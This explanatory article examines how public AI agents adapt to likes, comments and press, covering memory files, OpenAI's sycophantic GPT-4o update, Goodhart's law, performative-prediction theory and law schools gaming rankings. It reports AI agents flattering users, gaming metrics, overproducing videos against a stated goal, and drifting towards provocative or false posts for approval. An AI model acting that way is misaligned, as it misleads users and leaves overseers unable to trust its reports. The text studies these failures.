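# AI agents that watch their own public reception and adapt to it

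## How a public AI agent learns from its own reception

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, choosing its own actions and carrying them out with tools such as a web browser or a social media account. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Definitions of an agent vary between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents. It adds no definition of its own, but includes only systems with four properties: autonomy (the system makes consequential decisions without continuous input from a user), goal complexity (it can break a broad objective such as "make money" into steps), environmental interaction (it can change things in the world as well as converse) and generality (it can handle vague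 instructions and new tasks). Rodrigue's *What is a social media AI agent?* (2026), a guide from the software company Hootsuite, explains that an agent decides what to post and when. A scheduler that publishes a prepared post every Tuesday at ten would not meet the Index's criteria.

A public-facing agent publishes where strangers can read and answer it. Its operator, the person or company that deploys it, sets its goal and can edit its instructions. Sometimes the goal is to gain an audience. *How I built @moltybuilds90's autonomous loop*, by swapp19902, describes an agent whose only job is to reach 10,000 followers on X. Other agents have no such target. The first directive of *void*, an open-source agent that Cameron Pfiffer published for Bluesky and X, is to "just exist". Many operators want several things at once, perhaps accuracy, a steady voice and a growing readership. These aims can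 conflict, since an accurate post may be dull. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats such combined objectives as one mark of a complex goal.

An agent's reception is the audience's whole response to it, including likes, follower counts, comments, and commentary published elsewhere. Counts summarize the reactions of many people without explaining them, while a comment may give a reason but comes from one person, who may be wrong or joking. An agent that can read both can use them to improve its work, but they could also lead it to become whatever its audience rewards.

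### One turn of the cycle

Larry is an agent that markets products on TikTok, and its working notes appear on skills.sh, a directory of instruction files for agents. One of its videos opened with the line "$500 vs $5000 taste" and drew about 1,000 views. The notes list that opening under "Losers" as "too aspirational", with the general lesson that relatable pain works better than an aspirational boast. They also list openings to try, including before-and-after pictures of specific rooms. Larry is required to log every experiment in memory and check performance before posting anything similar. Its owner, Ollie, must approve each post before it goes out.

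Larry's notes cover the whole cycle of posting, collecting, interpreting, storing and posting again. *AI Agents for Social Media* (Kalum, 2026), a guide from the software company Metricool, describes the same cycle in general terms. In its example, an agent finds that short videos draw three times as many comments as text posts on LinkedIn and prioritizes video from then on.

The feedback an agent receives depends partly on its developer's choices. Void's software checks for notifications every 30 seconds by default and passes replies, mentions and quotations to the model. It discards likes and reposts, and it logs new followers without telling the model. An agent on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gets more. Each check-in starts with a request that returns the agent's karma score and new comments on its posts, according to a copy of the network's instructions hosted by Implexa.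 The comment counts that agents collect can also be unreliable. In the AI Village, a project where AI Digest has language models work on shared goals in public, agents started blogs in November 2025 and were told to build an audience. One agent found nine comments on a farewell post, another found seven, and a third found a header announcing ten with no comments beneath it, according to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), a summary that a language model wrote and that may contain errors.

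Interpretation is the weakest step, because a view count doesn't show why a video did well or badly. If a video gets only 1,000 views, the opening line may have put viewers off, but the posting time, the platform's recommendation system or luck could have produced the same number. An agent that writes "too aspirational" in its notes is guessing, but in later sessions it treats the guess as a finding. It may never test the guess, because once it stops making aspirational videos, it also stops collecting evidence about them.

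### Four routes from audience to behaviour

Public reception can change an agent's behavior through text in its current context, notes in a memory file, web searches, and changes that its operator or developer makes. The table separates that last group into edits to the agent's instructions and changes to the model's weights (the internal numerical values that training sets), because editing instructions is much quicker.

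| Route | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the current context | The next reply | Until the session ends |
| Notes in a memory file | The next session | Until the agent or operator edits the file |
| Web searches | Once somebody publishes and a search finds the page | As long as the page stays online |
| New instructions | Minutes to hours | Until the next edit |
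| New weights | The next model update | Until the developer retrains the model or restores an old version |

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Within a session, the model responds to its context, the text it can take in at once. If that text includes five mocking replies to a post, they influence the agent's next answer just as an instruction might. The agent has not stored the replies at this point, so a new session starts without them.

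Software around the model can save text to files and load it in later sessions. *Memory overview*, a page in the documentation for the widely used open-source agent program OpenClaw, says the model "only remembers what gets saved to disk". Long-term notes are kept in the file MEMORY.md, which loads at the start of each session along with notes from today and yesterday. The agent can search older notes. A separate file, SOUL.md, holds the agent's persona, meaning its intended character, interests and manner. The agent also reads this file at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an account by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several OpenClaw agents.

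What an agent learns about its audience can persist for months after the conversation that prompted it. In void's case, it can also change the persona, since one of the agent's three core memory blocks holds its "evolving personality" and another holds its picture of the current social environment. Drift is a lasting change away from the persona or from earlier conduct.

In OpenClaw, a background process promotes short-term notes to MEMORY.md only if they pass several thresholds, and it excludes material from untrusted sources. This should keep a stranger's comment from becoming a permanent memory, but the agent's own conclusion about which posts strangers like may still get through, because the process accepts notes that derive from the agent. OpenClaw's default instructions also let an agent review and update MEMORY.md without asking.

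An agent with a search tool can look up its own name or come across an article about itself while researching something else. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok searched for its surname and found a viral joke about itself. Search results enter the agent's context, and the agent can then copy them into memory. Articles and jokes about an agent tend to concern it as a character, whereas a like or a reply concerns a single post. The operator can wipe the agent's memory file but can't remove an article from the web, so the next search may bring it back. Developers also train new models partly on web text, so the same article can later affect a model's weights.

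Botto, an AI artist designed by Mario Klingemann, learns from audience votes. It generates up to 70,000 images a week, and a "taste model" selects 350 of them for a public vote. The votes then train the taste model to imitate the voters, according to Botto's documentation, and also determine which features of the text prompts the system reuses. The designers limited the influence of popularity in two ways. In training, 500 votes from 500 people count for more than 2,000 from a single voter. Part of each selection must also differ from anything the audience has seen, so that Botto does not settle into a niche too quickly.

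### Scores the agent never sees

Void isn't shown the likes on its posts, but anyone on Bluesky can see them, including its operator. Suppose an operator tries two versions of an agent's instructions for a week each and keeps the one that drew more likes. The agent never saw the counts or stored a lesson from them, yet its behaviour has moved towards what the audience prefers. Repeating the choice every week would move it further. The operator's selection changes the agent's behaviour much as learning would, so hiding the counts from the agent blocks only some of the ways they can influence it.

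The same thing happened on a large scale in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two points at which user approval affected the update. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

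The other point was the decision to launch. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it, and OpenAI sided with the users. The model did not need access to a tally of its ratings at either point.

The repair shows how much the two outside routes differ in speed. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours even though that version already existed.

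### Products that adjust posts to performance

*The Influence Evolution*, a policy brief by Muñoz and Pericàs Riera published in May 2025, describes an imagined day in the life of an autonomous AI influencer. The day ends at six in the evening, when the influencer reviews its engagement figures and adjusts the next day's content. Muñoz and Pericàs Riera call such scenarios speculative. By September 2025, Birdeye was offering businesses a "fully autonomous AI" that plans, creates and publishes posts, with optional human review. It draws partly on the customer's own best-performing content (*Introducing the Social Publishing Agent*, 2025).

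Other companies sell versions of the loop with more supervision. Apaya's *AI social media manager that runs your accounts for you* advertises a service that collects analytics every two hours, uses them to shape the next campaign and drafts that campaign automatically. Posts wait for the customer's approval unless the customer turns on automatic publishing, and people still handle replies to comments. HubSpot's *Breeze Social Media Agent*, a beta product, bases its suggestions partly on an account's past performance, and a person approves every post. According to Rodrigue's guide, some agents also run A/B tests, publishing two versions of a post to see which does better. All of this is sales material, which shows that companies sell the loop but is not evidence that it improves posts.

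Approving each post protects against a single bad one but protects less well against drift. A customer who reviews drafts one at a time may find every one acceptable and never notice that this month's are shriller than last month's. The customer is probably also watching the same engagement figures as the agent.

### Reactivity and Goodhart's law

Social scientists call it reactivity when people, institutions or agents change their behaviour because somebody observes, measures or evaluates them. The term does not imply that the change is good or bad. If a teacher prepares more carefully on the day an inspector visits, the lesson might be better or merely better rehearsed, but the inspector no longer sees an ordinary one. An AI agent would show reactivity if it wrote differently about the same subject when it could see an audience's scores than when it could not.

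Goodhart's law may then apply. In its familiar short version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships on which monetary policy relied tended to break down once the authorities used them for control. Likes may track quality reasonably well while nobody writes for likes. Once an agent selects its posts by likes, it picks up everything that raises them, including flattery, outrage and good timing, and the link to quality weakens. Gaming means raising a score without improving what it is meant to measure. OpenAI's ratings fit this pattern. A thumbs-down was useful because it usually meant that something had gone wrong, but users also tended to favour agreeable answers, and training on their ratings probably amplified that preference.

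Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that Botto's voters may face a conflict between choosing what they like and choosing what they think will sell, so what their votes measure can change. Botto's *Creative Reasoning* describes a newer part of the system that rates its own images for "Populist Appeal" and "Meme Potential", among other qualities, before anyone has voted. An estimate of the public's response therefore helps shape the image.

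### Correction or reception-seeking

Responding to an audience is often the right thing to do. If readers point out that an agent has misstated the result of a medical trial and the agent fixes the mistake, that is correction, and the audience has made the work more accurate. The same agent is reception-seeking if it drops caveats because posts with caveats get fewer likes. Reception-seeking means changing behaviour to win approval or attention, whether or not the change makes the work more accurate or useful. It can improve a post by accident. For example, an agent may remove a false figure only because posts with false figures get fewer likes, but it will put a false figure back when doing so gets more likes.

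In real cases, it is often hard to tell whether an agent is correcting its faults or seeking approval. In May 2026, AI Digest's staff asked the agents of the AI Village to run YouTube channels, favour quality over quantity and release between one and ten videos each. Several agents published ten on the first day and celebrated reaching the maximum. A staff member told them that this was the opposite of the goal and limited them to one upload a day. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026), another summary by a language model, recounts that the agents then began to review one another's videos in detail, catching overlapping labels, silent endings and missing qualifications. It describes them as having "genuinely internalized" the criticism. Finding and fixing specific faults looks like correction, but the people who set the agents' goals had just rebuked them, and an agent that only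 wanted those people's approval would have had good reason to do the same.

Evidence about any agent that changes its behavior after reading its reviews has to show whether the change is a correction or reception-seeking. Practical tests can distinguish the two, mainly by creating situations where the accurate response is not the one the audience approves of. Without such a contrast, a change that follows praise or criticism is consistent with both explanations.

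## What formal models of feedback show

A formal model replaces the agent and its audience with a few explicit rules, so that anyone can calculate their consequences. Such models can show which conditions would make an agent drift and which would prevent drift. Finding out whether a particular agent meets those conditions requires observing it.

### Selecting posts by likes

As an invented example, suppose an agent writes careful posts, which average 10 likes, and provocative posts, which average 14. Of the careful posts, 5% contain a false claim, compared with 15% of the provocative ones. The agent starts with a round of 90 careful and 10 provocative posts, then divides each later round of 100 in proportion to the total likes each type got in the previous round. In the first round, careful posts get 900 likes and provocative posts get 140, so provocative posts make up 140/1,040, or 13.5%,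 of the second round.

The rule is simpler when stated as odds, the ratio of provocative to careful posts. The odds start at 1 to 9, and each round multiplies them by 14/10.

| Rounds completed | Provocative posts | Average likes per post | Posts with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10.4 | 6.0% |
| 5 | 37% | 11.5 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 76% | 13.1 | 12.6% |
| 20 | 99% | 14.0 | 14.9% |

False claims spread because they are more common in the type of post that readers like. No one asked for them, and the agent never considers whether a post is true. An operator who watched only the average number of likes would see it rise by a quarter in ten rounds and might well conclude that the agent was improving.

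A smaller advantage slows this process but doesn't change where it ends. If provocative posts drew 11 likes instead of 14, their share would be 22% after ten rounds and 93% after fifty.

*An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity* (2026) models content providers and readers using replicator dynamics, a rule under which more successful strategies spread. Providers choose how much effort to invest, and readers choose whether to search for good content or take what comes. In this model, careful production and selective reading both die out if readers can hardly tell good content from bad. If readers can tell well enough and the incentives suit both sides, good and poor content coexist.

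The worked example assumes that the agent sees its likes, remembers them and acts on them. A real agent may not do all three. Void never receives its likes, another agent may have no memory file, and a third may read its figures without changing its behavior. Drift would take five times as long if an agent acted on its likes in only one round out of five, and would not happen by this route if it never acted on them. Which case applies has to be measured, as does the exchange rate between likes and truth. Some of the experiments on language models described later measure that rate.

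### When the audience changes too

Readers' tastes stay fixed in that example. In reality, some readers who dislike provocation will leave, and those who stay may get used to it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave machine learning researchers a general way to study systems that alter the data they learn from. Its opening example is a bank that judges a loan applicant risky, charges a high interest rate and thereby makes default more likely. A published ranking of law schools can similarly affect the schools it ranks.

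Perdomo and colleagues use θ for a system's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of the data that appear once the system is in use. For a posting agent, θ could be the tone of its posts, and D(θ) the reactions it would get from the readers it has when it posts in that tone. The agent collects reactions, picks the tone that fits them best, posts in that tone and repeats the process. They call this repeated risk minimization, or retraining. A setting is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

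Suppose the tone that readers prefer is 2 + 0.5 × the current tone, where 0 is neutral and higher numbers are more provocative. An agent that starts at 0 finds that its readers prefer 2 and moves there. Readers exposed to a tone of 2 prefer 3, and readers exposed to 3 prefer 3.5. Each move halves the agent's distance from 4, the tone at which readers prefer what they are already getting.

The slope of 0.5 measures how strongly the agent's behaviour affects its audience. With a slope of 1.2, the agent would move from 0 to 2, 4.4, 7.3 and 10.7, taking larger and larger steps and never settling. A real agent would presumably hit some limit, such as the platform's rules.

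Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β. Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss, the penalty for a poor fit: γ measures how sharply it curves around its best point, and β how strongly its gradient responds to changes in the data or the settings. With squared error, as in the tone example, γ/β equals 1, so the slope must be below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases in which retraining fails when any one of their assumptions is dropped. In one toy case, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so the predictor alternates between 0 and 1 forever. An agent could keep switching in the same way if its audience tired of whatever it had just been given.

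A stable point can be a poor result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one example in which stable points can be arbitrarily far from the best available result, and another in which methods for finding a stable point reach the worst result. In the tone example, readers of a neutral agent wanted a tone of 2. The agent settles at 4, where its figures would show a perfect fit, but the extra 2 comes from its own influence.

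Hardt (2026) is more optimistic in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. He splits the response to a system into a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the system, and an echo of the system's own output. In the tone example, the stable signal contributes the 2 and the echo contributes 0.5 × the current tone. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on extreme settings makes retraining converge to a multiple of the stable signal, however strong a positive echo is. For example, with a slope of 1.2 and a penalty that halves every step's target, the rule becomes 1 + 0.6 × the current tone, and the agent settles at 2.5. Hardt also describes a platform where 90% of a click reflects display ranking and 10% reflects the item's quality, and repeated optimization eventually settles on quality.

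This result is good news only if the stable part of the response reflects quality, which the proof does not require. If readers have a lasting taste for provocation that does not depend on the agent, the agent converges on provocation by the same theorem.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same settings always produce the same data. But audiences remember past events, so a tone that worked in March may fail after a scandal in April. Hardt allows the response to vary over time and finds that the influence of the starting point still fades if the system's effect on the data stays weak enough relative to the penalty. The system may then keep adjusting to its changing audience without ever settling.

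Chance also matters, because an agent sees only a sample of reactions. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how an error in one round affects the data for the next. They tested their method partly on a system that routes questions to language models and learns only from the responses its own choices produce. Standard confidence regions, which ignore error carried over from earlier rounds, contained the stable point much less often than they should have. In the tone example, an agent that misreads its first round by 1 point still carries 0.5 points of that error one round later. With a slope of 0.9, about a third of the error would remain after ten rounds.

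### Fitting an audience or changing it

An agent can get a better response by learning what its readers like or by making them easier to please. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls these learning and steering. It splits a new model's expected loss into the loss on the present data and the change in loss that results when the model shifts the data. Reducing either part lowers the total, so the total alone does not show which part fell.

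A coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates the difference. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast adds 0.3 points to the true chance. A forecast of about 64% is stable, because the true chance is then also 64%. A forecast of 75% is too high, since it raises the true chance only to 67.5%, but it has the lowest average squared error of any forecast. Its error is 0.225, against 0.230 for the stable forecast, because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable.

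Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system would discover this kind of strategy. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. The incentive is revealed if a learner with ample capacity and training would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the task is too hard.

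One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. The researchers set the agents to maximise only the current round's reward, so they should have defected, and agents trained with a basic algorithm did. Under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, agents in large populations often cooperated. The selection process favoured learners whose past behaviour had left them in a better position, even though no individual learner was trying to improve its future. Even without this selection process, a simple algorithm called Q-learning, again set to ignore future rewards, kept cooperating in three of five runs.

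An operator who keeps the most popular version of an agent each week runs a small outer loop of this kind. If a version makes its readers more receptive during the week, it will have better figures and the operator will keep it, even if it was instructed only to write a good next post. The learners in these tests were far simpler than language models, so the result shows that the mechanism is possible but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

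Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and types of user who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed their interests faster and by a larger amount. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that population-based training amplified them, and only when the recommender was more than 60% accurate.

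The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners among several copies of the environment, so that when one learner changed its surroundings, a competitor would get the benefit. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level, except in some small populations, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy did not work well in the news simulation.

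### Language models that learn from their users

Several papers from 2026 extend this work to models that generate text or images. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a model that produces several candidates. Users choose one, and their choices become training data for the next model. Each round multiplies an output's share by a factor that depends on its appeal, much as the odds grew by a factor of 14/10 in the first worked example. Users' preferences also drift towards whatever the model produces.

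If the audience's tastes are fixed, the most popular type of post always wins, but if tastes follow the output, any type with a large enough initial advantage can win, and the audience then comes to prefer it. Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator. When users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over. The researchers also tested GPT-2, an early language model, on news text.

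Adding outside data prevented the takeover. When 90% of each training batch came from a fixed, balanced set of real images, the mix stayed close to even whichever preference users started with. Wei and colleagues prove that enough outside data gives a single stable outcome, but because the proof relies on worst-case bounds, at the settings in their image tests it would apply only if the model made less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. Only the experiments support stability at a 10% share, and most settings were run once.

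The same idea applies to the first worked example. If half of each round's posts kept the original mix and likes decided the other half, provocative posts would settle at about 15% of the total instead of approaching 100%. If only a fifth kept the original mix, provocative posts would reach about 43%.

A takeover may require selection by users. Hardt analyses a language model that trains on a mixture of real text and its own unfiltered output. With unlimited data, any constant share of real text eventually returns the model to the real distribution, while a model that trains only on its own output does not change. This result leaves out the sampling errors that can degrade a model over repeated training, but it suggests that users' choices determine the direction of the drift in Wei and colleagues' system.

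When several models compete, users can also choose which one to talk to. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) simulated 5,000 users with varied politics and four models that started out nearly alike. Users tended to pick a model that suited their politics, each model moved towards the average feedback from its own users, and a correcting force pulled all four back towards a common baseline. The small initial differences between the models grew, and the models mostly kept their initial left-to-right order. Randomly reassigning the feedback among the models removed most of the effect, even though users still sorted themselves by politics.

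The models moved apart only when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback to overcome the correcting force. Törnberg and colleagues took plausible values for user choice from an experiment with people. They took values for the models' responsiveness from training real language models on simulated feedback from mostly Democratic or mostly Republican audiences. These values fall on both sides of the threshold for moving apart, so the simulation does not predict that AI models will split along political lines. They note that they have not tested whether users would notice the differences this training produced and choose between models accordingly.

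### How likes come apart from quality

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against equating performative prediction with Goodhart's law. An agent could change its readers' tastes even if likes measured those tastes perfectly, and likes can stop tracking quality without any change in the readers. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy, such as a like count, can diverge from the goal it stands for.

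Noise alone is enough to cause regressional failure. If likes equal quality plus luck, the most-liked posts will tend to be both good and lucky. If quality and luck are normally distributed and vary equally, a post 4 points above average in likes will, on average, be only 2 points above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents, calls it the easiest kind of failure to handle, since anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the scores. Both are right, because discounting corrects the estimate of a post's quality but does not make likes a better guide to which post is best.

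Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes the proxy beyond the range in which people observed its link to the goal. Among posts with 5 to 20 likes, the better-liked ones may be clearer. That pattern may not hold for posts with 50,000 likes, which could have spread because people were mocking them.

In causal failure, the agent intervenes on something that raises the score without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so an automated grader may learn to favour length, and a model optimized against that grader will produce longer answers that are no better. The first worked example could become this kind of failure. An agent that only keeps its most popular posts is selecting. Once it concludes that provocation earns likes and starts adding it to careful posts, it is manipulating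 the measure directly, and it can go much further than it could by selecting among its ordinary posts.

Adversarial failure requires another party with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. An operator who gives an agent a follower target creates a similar incentive, and the agent may buy followers. Outsiders can exploit the measure too, for example by organizing likes for posts they want the agent to imitate.

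The damage done by pursuing likes depends partly on rare, extreme cases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. Such gaps are probably common on social media, where a post can go viral for reasons unrelated to its quality. An agent that studies its few most-liked posts would then learn mostly from those whose likes were least informative about quality.

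## Field studies of institutions under public rankings

U.S. News & World Report, an American magazine, published its first ranking of law schools in 1987 and has ranked them every year since 1990. In 2003, 178 of 186 deans signed a letter to everyone who registered for the Law School Admission Test, questioning the ranking's quality. Many schools were nevertheless spending money and staff time to raise their positions, which makes them a well-documented case of institutions that read their public scores and changed in response.

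The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how law schools responded to public rankings in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007). They held 136 open-ended interviews, mostly with law school administrators and professors, in two waves of 66 and 70, and visited seven schools. Some deans had worked in law schools before the rankings existed and could describe both periods, according to *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification*, a published conversation (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). Some schools refused to let the researchers in, so the sample may lean towards people who were comfortable talking about rankings.

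*Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) describes the formula the magazine used at the time. Reputation made up 40% of a school's score, with 25% from a survey of academics and 15% from a survey of legal practitioners. Selectivity counted for 25%, half of it from new students' median LSAT score. Employment and bar passage counted for 20%, and resources such as spending per student and library size for 15%. The magazine added up the weighted scores, rescaled them so the top school scored 100, and gave the best 50 schools a numerical rank. It sorted the remaining 130 or so into three tiers.

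### How a ranking can make itself true

In a self-fulfilling prophecy, reactions to a measure make its stated or implied claims come true. Espeland and Sauder found that law school rankings could become self-fulfilling through outside audiences, reputation surveys, budgets and the schools' efforts to conform.

Suppose two law schools are equally good, but chance puts one just above the line between the second and third tiers and the other just below it. If strong applicants prefer the higher one, its next class will have better test scores, and the formula will then give it a higher rank because of those scores rather than by chance. An administrator whose school had fallen to the third tier told the researchers that students asked why they should come and employers asked why they should hire from it, "so we get less-good students."

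Past rankings could influence new ones through reputation surveys. At each law school, the magazine surveyed the dean, the academic dean, the head of the appointments committee and the most recently tenured professor, according to *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification* (Espeland, 2016). None of these people could know about 180 schools well, and last year's ranking was an easy guide to the ones they didn't know well.

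The evidence that rankings affect law schools' reputations is mixed. Richard Schmalbeck's *The Durability of Law School Reputation* (2001), which Sauder and Lancaster summarize, found that a drop in rank in one year did not lower a school's reputation score in the next year's survey. Stake and Alexeev's *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* found that the rankings influenced the professors and lawyers who answered the surveys, especially for lower-ranked schools. Both findings could be right if raters have firm opinions about famous schools and rely on the ranking for the rest, or if reputations change over several years but not within one.

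Rankings also affected budgets. One dean said that trustees asked why they should give more money to a school that was dropping in the rankings, and that alumni wondered whether to support a school going in the wrong direction. A school that loses funding for this reason may well become worse.

Schools also became more like what the formula measured. The magazine applied one formula to all of them, including schools that existed mainly to train public-interest lawyers. Kaidesoja (2022) points out in *A theoretical framework for explaining the paradox of university rankings* that the formula had no indicator for the quality of teaching, the well-being of students or a school's ties to its local community. A public-interest school could rise in the rankings by admitting the applicants with the highest test scores, while losing whatever had made it different.

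### One scale for every school

The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts on one shared scale. A rank of 28th does not show a reader the school's strong tax programme or its evening classes. The deans repeatedly complained about this in interviews. They could all say what was distinctive about their schools but had trouble getting anyone to listen.

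A shared scale also ranks each school precisely against every other, so a school can do as well as it did last year and still fall because schools ranked near it improved or learned to report their figures more cleverly. Espeland describes this as a source of the deans' anxiety, along with their sense that they had to follow a formula against their own professional judgement.

Sauder and Lancaster reconstructed the scores behind the rankings for 2000 to 2003 and found that they roughly formed a bell curve, with most schools near the middle. The cutoffs between the upper tiers fell in this middle range, so a trivial change in score could move a school from one tier to another. Among the top 50, about 68% of schools changed rank in an average year, mostly because of differences too small to be meaningful. Years later, Sauder suggested that deans teach their audiences that a change of one place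 isn't meaningful, although a change of ten may be.

### Money, work and gaming

In the early years, some deans threw the rankings away, but they began to pay attention when alumni and students reacted. Ossandón and colleagues explain that resistance failed because deans could not control where applicants went, and those choices fed into the next ranking. One dean described faculties and administrators who dismissed the rankings as "a bunch of hooey" until the school dropped and the trustees wanted to know why.

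Espeland and Sauder group the changes that followed under resources, work and gaming. Schools spent money in ways that could raise their rank without improving anyone's education. They moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high LSAT scores, whose enrolment would raise the school's median score. They also printed expensive brochures and sent them to the people who filled in the reputation surveys.

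Staff jobs also changed. Career offices, which had mainly counselled students, now had to get the employment figure as high as possible. Admissions officers gave test scores more weight. Some associate deans knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low, and people good at managing numbers were taking over these posts.

Schools gamed the rankings in many ways. They encouraged applicants with no chance of admission to apply, because rejecting them made the school look more selective. They kept the first-year class small and admitted transfer students in the second year, when test scores no longer counted toward the ranking. Some raised their employment figures by hiring their own jobless graduates until the reporting date or paying firms to take them on. Espeland also describes schools that collected the reputation surveys sent to their staff and completed them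 together to mark down close competitors.

Espeland argues that administrators gamed the rankings because changing a number was usually much easier than changing what it measured. A reputation takes years to build, but the ranking came out annually. Most administrators also thought the measures were illegitimate, which probably made it easier to justify manipulating them. Espeland expects less gaming where people respect the measure, have enough time to improve, and get credit for effort as well as results.

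Outside pressure curbed some of the gaming of law school rankings. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployed graduates sued law schools over their glowing job statistics, and members of Congress threatened to regulate the schools. The American Bar Association (ABA), which accredits law schools, and U.S. News then began asking whether each job was temporary, part-time or funded by the school, and whether it required a law degree.

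The interviews are good evidence of how administrators reasoned, because many administrators independently said they had made a decision because of the ranking even though it made little educational sense. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how large the ranking's effect was. A dean may blame the ranking for a choice that competition or a tight budget would have forced anyway. The magazine ranked every accredited law school, so the researchers had no unranked schools for comparison.

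### How much a change in rank mattered

Sauder and Lancaster measured the effect on admissions using records from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school with itself in other years, which removes the influence of anything constant about it, such as its location or long-standing prestige. They also adjusted for its size and for national changes from year to year. They matched application figures with the ranking published two years earlier, because applicants would have consulted that edition.

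| Outcome | One place higher in the top 50 | Top tier compared with fourth tier |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 18.6 more | 177 more |
| Applicants scoring 160 or above on the LSAT | 0.13 percentage points more | 2.6 points more |
| Admitted students who enrolled | 0.18 points more | No clear difference |
| Applicants admitted | 0.20 points fewer | No clear difference |

These effects are small for a move of one place in the ranking, but schools often moved several places. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 ranking. The following year, its applications dropped from 1,915 to 1,536, or almost 20%, compared with an average drop of 9% for the top tier. The number of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 fell from 614 to 444. Rank had almost no effect on tuition.

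Sauder and Lancaster then tested whether these reactions affected later rankings. Each additional percentage point of high-scoring applicants was associated with a position 0.47 places higher. Since a one-place rise brings 0.13 percentage points more high scorers, it leads to a further rise of 0.13 × 0.47, or about 0.06 of a place. A school that rose ten places by luck would therefore gain only about 0.6 of a place more through this channel.

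Sauder and Lancaster's figures indicate a milder effect than the spiral they describe. In the model of an agent adjusting its tone, runaway change required a slope above 1. They estimate the direct carryover of rank from one year to the next at 0.70, and adding the 0.06 brings the total to only 0.76. On these numbers, a lucky rise would fade, though more slowly than without the feedback. Budgets and reputation surveys might strengthen the loop, but the analysis did not measure them. The researchers also couldn't compare each school with itself in this test, because that adjustment overlaps too closely with past rank.

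These figures are also hard to read as cause and effect. A school may become more popular for some other reason, such as hiring a well-known professor, and its rank and applications will then rise together. Comparing the same school across years doesn't rule this out. The time lag helps somewhat, and so does the statistical noise behind many changes in rank, since noise should be unrelated to how a school is actually doing. A stronger test would compare schools that narrowly made a tier with schools that narrowly missed it.

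Later studies found applicants less responsive to rankings. Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, compared changes in rank with changes in students' preferences the following year. The correlation was at best very weakly positive, and often weakly negative. Frye and Ryan suggest that applicants now have many other sources of information. However, they infer preferences from the test scores and college grades of the students who enrol, and a school can use scholarships to keep those from falling after a bad year in the rankings. The interviewed deans said they did this, so a weak correlation could partly reflect the schools' own reaction to the ranking.

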